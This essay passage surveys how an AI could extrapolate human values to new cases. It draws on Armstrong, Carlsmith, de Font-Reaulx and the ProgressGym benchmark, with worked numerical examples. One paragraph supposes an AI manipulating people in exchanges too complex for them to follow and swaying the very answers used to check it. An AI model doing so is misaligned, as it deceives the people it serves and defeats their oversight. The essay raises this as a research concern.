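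Legal equality developed in the opposite direction, from many intuitions to one concept. Armstrong said on AXRP that people's feelings about fairness depend heavily on the situation, and that a storyteller can use them to make almost any behaviour seem right or wrong. Legal equality reflects some of these feelings but not others, and it still permits a good deal of inequality. It also contains far less information than the feelings it came from. He thinks that if people discarded the concept and built a new one from the same feelings, they might not arrive at anything very close to it.

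In 1776 the American Declaration of Independence held that "all men are created equal", and supporters of votes for women later drew on the same idea. Armstrong counts this extension as a success. He sees a fairly straight line from one to the other, although the result seems to contradict what its drafters wrote and intended. The case is a useful test because only some of the standards would count it as a success.

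### Predicting the world

Prediction is the easiest standard to apply, since observations can test it without anybody's opinion. The physicist's concept of temperature does very well because it helps predict when water boils and how gases expand. Felt warmth also helps predict when people put on coats. An AI that judged concepts only by prediction would keep both, and would still have to find out which one a speaker means by "keep the benches warm". It could predict what the speaker would answer, but it would then be using the speaker's answer as the standard instead of prediction.

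Prediction can't show whether extending the vote to women was good. A historian might have correctly forecast it from changes in education and work, and another might also correctly forecast that some country will take the vote away from women.

Armstrong's explanation is that human values have no external ground truth for an AI to find. He thinks people have pieces of values and preferences, formed in many real and imagined situations, that contradict one another when anyone tries to make them precise. He concludes that no theory guarantees either that an AI can extend human values well or that it must fail.

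Armstrong's practical conclusion requires only a weaker premise than the one he claims. Some philosophers would reject his premise because they believe that moral facts exist regardless of what people think. But even if such facts exist, nobody has an instrument that measures them, so an AI couldn't check its extrapolations against them.

### What people say about the new case

Researchers can measure how well an extrapolation agrees with people's judgments by asking them, as Lake and colleagues did with numbers and Wynn and colleagues did with stolen quarters. This works best when people understand the new case and mostly agree about it. Suppose 70 per cent of people call a new practice harmful. A learner that gives "harmful" a probability of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.88 bits per answer, while one that gives it 0.99 averages 2.00 bits. The loss is lowest when the learner's probability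 matches the share of people who give that answer, but it doesn't measure whether the majority is right.

People's answers also depend on details that a survey may leave out. The essay *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* gives the example of leaving a party early. Most people think this is fine, but not if it is their sister's bachelorette party. An AI system that learned only from answers about parties in general would wrongly extend them to the bachelorette party.

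The more serious difficulty is that people may later regret their first answers. If asked about votes for women, most of the declaration's signatories would probably have said no, and a prior tuned on their answers would have counted the later extension as an error. Armstrong describes asking people as a stopgap for current systems. In a discussion of *Value generalisation 2*, he proposes the more demanding test of showing that an AI generalises human values at least as well as any human would. Applying this test would require a way to tell which humans generalise them well.

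### What people would say after reflection

Philosophers often appeal to the answers people would give if they had more knowledge and more time to think. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents a strong version of this idea, in which "What is right?" is a question about the result of extending our present way of making decisions in directions like these. Researchers can test small steps of this process by giving people more facts and a week to think, then seeing whether their answers change. They can't run the whole process, so they can't score a prior directly against its result.

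Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, describes how the process might go in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). Philosophers propose a general account of a concept and check it against cases. For instance, they might define knowledge as justified true belief, then consider someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and justified, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge. Philosophers can then change the definition or reject the intuition, and they keep adjusting both until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium.

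Carlsmith points out that this is a way of generalising out of distribution. Familiar cases act as training data, and the philosopher has to extend the concept beyond them. Unlike an ordinary learner, the philosopher may also change the labels on the familiar cases. Someone who always thought eating meat was fine may decide on reflection that it is wrong.

Two careful people with the same intuitions could settle on different principles after reflection because they trust those intuitions to different degrees. Suppose, in a simple Bayesian example, that a convoluted principle agrees with all 20 of someone's intuitions, a simpler one agrees with 18, and the person's prior favours the simpler principle by 1,000 to 1. If they think each intuition has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the two disagreements favour the convoluted principle by a factor of 9², or 81, so the simpler one is still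 favoured by about 12 to 1. If they put that chance at 99 per cent, the factor is 99², or 9,801, and the convoluted principle is favoured by about 10 to 1.

Carlsmith asks for "human-like" philosophy and not simply correct philosophy because, he argues, there may be no uniquely correct way to extend existing moral practice to a new question, such as whether researchers may use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care that an AI extends it in their way, even if they can't describe that way. He expects advanced AI systems to become capable of such reasoning eventually, but getting them to use it is harder. Ethics may be especially hard because no later observation reveals who was right, and a consensus among philosophers wouldn't establish it either.

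He doesn't conclude that developers must settle all of ethics before they build advanced AI. A mistake about whether a hot dog is a sandwich does no harm, and an AI can often ask when it is unsure. Whatever makes a case borderline may also make it matter less, as with a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation that may or may not count as alive. An AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty could still behave honestly wherever it matters.

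Manipulation worries him more. People would rely on an AI's own sense of what counts as manipulation in exchanges too complicated for them to follow. They would also need the AI's help long before they had finished reflecting on the concept. Asking people would be a weak check, because an AI that manipulated them could also influence their answer.

### Why every judgement already uses values

Judging an extrapolation requires some idea of what it means to extrapolate well. Armstrong told AXRP that this idea is itself a judgement based on our values, and that it too has to be extrapolated to new situations. Deciding which human answers an AI should trust is circular in the same way. If we had a complete account of human values, feedback would be reliable exactly when it pointed towards that account, but without one we already need a view about what people value to decide which feedback to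 trust.

People can make value judgements even when they think they are stating facts. In Armstrong's example, a programmer tells a filter that articles in the form of lists are likely to be clickbait. "Clickbait" means something that attracts people's attention when this isn't good for them, so the programmer has made a value judgement about lists, perhaps without noticing.

*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, a short post on an alignment forum, applies this to a plan to avoid teaching an AI values. Under the plan, the AI would learn only factual concepts, from questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and people would use its answers to make the decisions themselves. The post claims that factual questions alone can't teach an AI to extend concepts to very unfamiliar situations, because how people revise their concepts depends on what they care about.

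The post sketches this argument without proving it, and the claim seems too strong for concepts like mass, which physicists revised mainly to make better predictions. The claim is more convincing for "death", because an AI that learned only the medical facts would have had no basis for defining death by loss of brain function rather than loss of heartbeat.

Appealing to reflection is still partly circular. *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* describes a hypothetical AI that has to learn what Bob means by "water". Something may count as water, in Bob's language, exactly when Bob would decide that it is water after unlimited thought. But if Bob used this as his definition, he would have to ask what he would decide, and to answer that he would have to ask again. He needs a concept that is about the liquid and not about himself. So an observer can score a prior against Bob's considered verdict, but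 Bob can't reach that verdict by asking what it would be.

Some extrapolations are still better than others. People can use their present values to judge a small change, then use the revised values to judge the next one, much as Franklin and colleagues describe parliaments clarifying concepts whenever a new situation arises. Armstrong is looking for any one of a family of extensions that people could accept and survive, rather than a single correct one. But small losses can add up. If each of 100 changes kept 99 per cent of what people cared about and the losses compounded, only about 37 per cent would be left. People at the end might not count this as a loss, since they would be judging with the values they had by then.

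### Acceptable under every remaining meaning

Another approach is to ask how badly things could go if the system had the wrong meaning, rather than which meaning is correct. Armstrong thinks that most people have no defined answer to how many human lives the Mona Lisa is worth, and that several answers are possible. Hardly any of these answers lead to a world without art or a world without people, so an AI could avoid both outcomes without choosing an answer.

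Statisticians can measure how far the remaining candidates can diverge. *Engression* (2023), a paper on prediction outside the range of the training data, defines this as the largest possible difference, at a distance δ beyond that range, between two functions in a given set that agree everywhere inside it. If no function in the set can change by more than L per unit of distance, the largest difference is 2Lδ, because one function could rise at the maximum rate while the other fell at the same rate.

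Suppose people have rated their comfort from 0 to 10 in rooms between 15 and 25 °C, and we assume that comfort changes by at most 1 point per degree. At 26 °C, two functions that fit all the ratings perfectly can differ by up to 2 points. At 30 °C they can differ by 10, which is the whole scale. If we assumed only that the function never reverses direction, and the scale had no upper limit, the two functions could differ by any amount at any distance from the rated temperatures.

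This standard measures how much the data leave open, given a set of candidate meanings, but it doesn't test the set itself. The limit of 1 point per degree is an assumption about untried temperatures, and assuming 0.1 instead would make the reported disagreement ten times smaller with the same ratings. A prior could therefore score perfectly by giving weight to only one meaning, even the wrong one. The standard also gives no guidance when two remaining meanings are exact opposites. It is more useful for limiting damage than for choosing between priors.

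### How values support one another

De Font-Reaulx argues that a prior over values can rule out many candidates in advance, because people's values are connected. He wants to solve what he calls the value generalisation problem. An AI can be right about every value a person ever reveals and still be wrong about the rest, including how they value new technologies and disasters that have never happened.

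Music services avoid this problem by comparing a listener with millions of others. De Font-Reaulx doubts that such statistics would work for highly personal situations, and they can't work for unprecedented ones. He proposes to calculate the value of an outcome, o, from its own value, r(o), and the difference it makes to other outcomes, x:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens regarding x if o occurs, minus the expected value if o doesn't. Both expected values use probabilities from the person's own model of the world.

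Suppose Miriam gets vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu. Flu has a value of −100 for her and its absence 0. She believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, so the vaccine's impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she dislikes injections by 1 point, the vaccination is worth 5 to her. If a company then invented a nasal spray that she believed would lower her risk to 2 per cent, its value would be −2 − (−10) = 8. An AI could work this out before Miriam had heard of such a spray.

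A prior with this structure would assign almost no probability to Miriam disliking flu and trusting the spray but seeing no value in it. An unstructured prior over 1,000 outcomes has to allow for 1,000 separate values. If all 1,000 depended on ten basic values, the AI would need to learn only those ten and the person's beliefs about how things affect one another. De Font-Reaulx complains that ordinary utility functions record how much Miriam values the vaccine but not why.

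This also helps with Filan's bank balance example. Armstrong suggested on AXRP that an AI should work out what Filan wants the money for. The effect of a longer blockchain would then be an empirical question. If the blockchain doesn't change what money can buy, the money should keep its value. But the deeper values might change too, as Filan objected, so the AI still needs a prior over them.

People may have many basic values. De Font-Reaulx lists fast cars, freedom of speech and Liverpool scoring among the things people care about. He thinks such a list can be reduced to more basic values, but a fan's delight in a goal may not serve any deeper purpose. The more values stand alone like this, the less their structure constrains how to extrapolate them.

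De Font-Reaulx's formula makes one disagreement between the standards precise. He asks what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it is almost harmless. Suppose the person's enjoyment is worth 5, serious illness is worth −100, and they think smoking raises their risk of illness by 1 percentage point. Smoking then has a value of 4. If the true increase is 20 points, the same formula gives −15. The smoker's current judgment matches the first figure, but they might agree with the second if they knew more. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which figure the AI should use, and the formula can't settle it. Reflection might also change more than the second figure captures, since people sometimes revise their basic values as well as their beliefs.

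### Predicting moral change from old books

Even if nobody can observe where reflection would end, history records how values have changed so far. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to learn from that record. They worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will reinforce today's moral mistakes, and they want systems that can anticipate moral progress such as the abolition of slavery.

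They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, laws and newspapers. To stand in for the people of the time, they trained two language models on the text from each of nine centuries, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. To compare the models' values, they asked each model 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews, condensed its answers into a list of 19 numbers, and measured whether two models' lists point in the same direction.

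One of their tests measures whether an AI trained on preferences up to a given century resembles the people of later centuries. For each century, the AI gets credit for its closest match among that century and all later ones. An AI that resembles the most recent century therefore gets full credit every time, while one that resembles only the 13th gets it once.

Some of the AI systems learned the current century's preferences. Others learned a forecast, which either continued recent changes in a straight line or allowed the rate of change to vary. Each system either built on the previous century's version or started afresh. The researchers used both reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a reward model on the preferences, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from them without a reward model. Higher scores in the table are better.

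| What the AI learned | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences, building on the last version | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Current preferences, starting afresh | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Straight-line forecast, building on the last version | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| Straight-line forecast, starting afresh | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Varying-rate forecast, building on the last version | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Varying-rate forecast, starting afresh | 29.5 | 29.8 |

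A system that made no forecast scored highest on this test of prediction. Forecasting helped in some of the RLHF runs, but with DPO all six scores were close together and every forecast did slightly worse than learning current preferences. The straight-line forecast never came first, which Qiu and colleagues take as a hint that moral progress is complicated. In another test, where the AI's answers also influenced the simulated people, the varying-rate forecast with DPO did best, scoring 38.96 against 38.65 for learning current preferences with RLHF. Both forecasts with RLHF damaged the model so badly that the researchers couldn't score it.

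Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive. They found their models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. All the models also started from Llama 3, and training on medieval text can't fully remove what Llama 3 had learned from modern text. The benchmark tests forecasting, but it isn't clear that it measures progress. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress, yet models score higher for resembling later centuries. If a society had become crueller, an AI that predicted this would have scored well.

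In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues suggest keeping people involved as their values change. A very capable AI would divide a complex task into parts that people can still guide. This avoids forecasting people's values, but it relies on the hypothesis that if every part matches what people want, the whole will too. Mai and colleagues say researchers need to measure how well this holds.

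### Whose prior the system learns

Every standard that refers to people leaves open which people count. Carlsmith compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" with the older question of whom an AI should be aligned to, and doesn't try to settle either. Agreement about ordinary cases doesn't help much, because the candidate meanings coincide in those cases. Armstrong thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because it is usually clear who is human, and that some of the biggest fights are about fetuses and embryos, where it isn't clear. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, people who now agree about human rights might find that they had meant different things.

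The case for one shared prior rests partly on biology and history. A comment on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* points out that human brains are very similar, that people's moral views have converged a lot even though modern life is very different from the conditions in which humans evolved, and that people can negotiate compromises where they still differ. Conquest, trade and shared media could have produced this convergence among people with different priors, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. The comment also accepts that correlations tend to break down at extremes, which is a reason to expect more disagreement in a very unfamiliar future.

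A single prior for everyone can also fail to match any community's views. Suppose 95 per cent of one community and 5 per cent of another, equally large, would call a new practice disrespectful. A learner with one prior for both would do best to predict 50 per cent, with an average loss of 1 bit per answer. A learner with a separate prior for each community would have an average loss of only 0.29 bits. Separate priors need more data, since each is learned from one community, but a hierarchical model could pool what the communities have in common and learn how much they differ, as with the bags of marbles. This would work only if the data covered several communities. Nearly all of ProgressGym's historical text is in English, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it has little cultural diversity.

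Separate priors work well for private choices, such as how an assistant should address its user, but not for questions that need one answer for everyone. A country can't both count a new kind of being as a person and not count it, so someone has to combine the priors or choose one.

Combining different people's preferences requires comparing how much each person cares. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* gives an example in which Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Bob rates it at 3.5 units of happiness and Alice at 1, but Alice's unit may be larger, and no outside observer can check. The essay discusses a proposal by Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms that people settle such questions by convention, and could have settled them differently. An AI could learn these conventions from what people do. But if Bob usually snatches the cookie before Alice can object, the AI would learn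 that the cookie goes to Bob.
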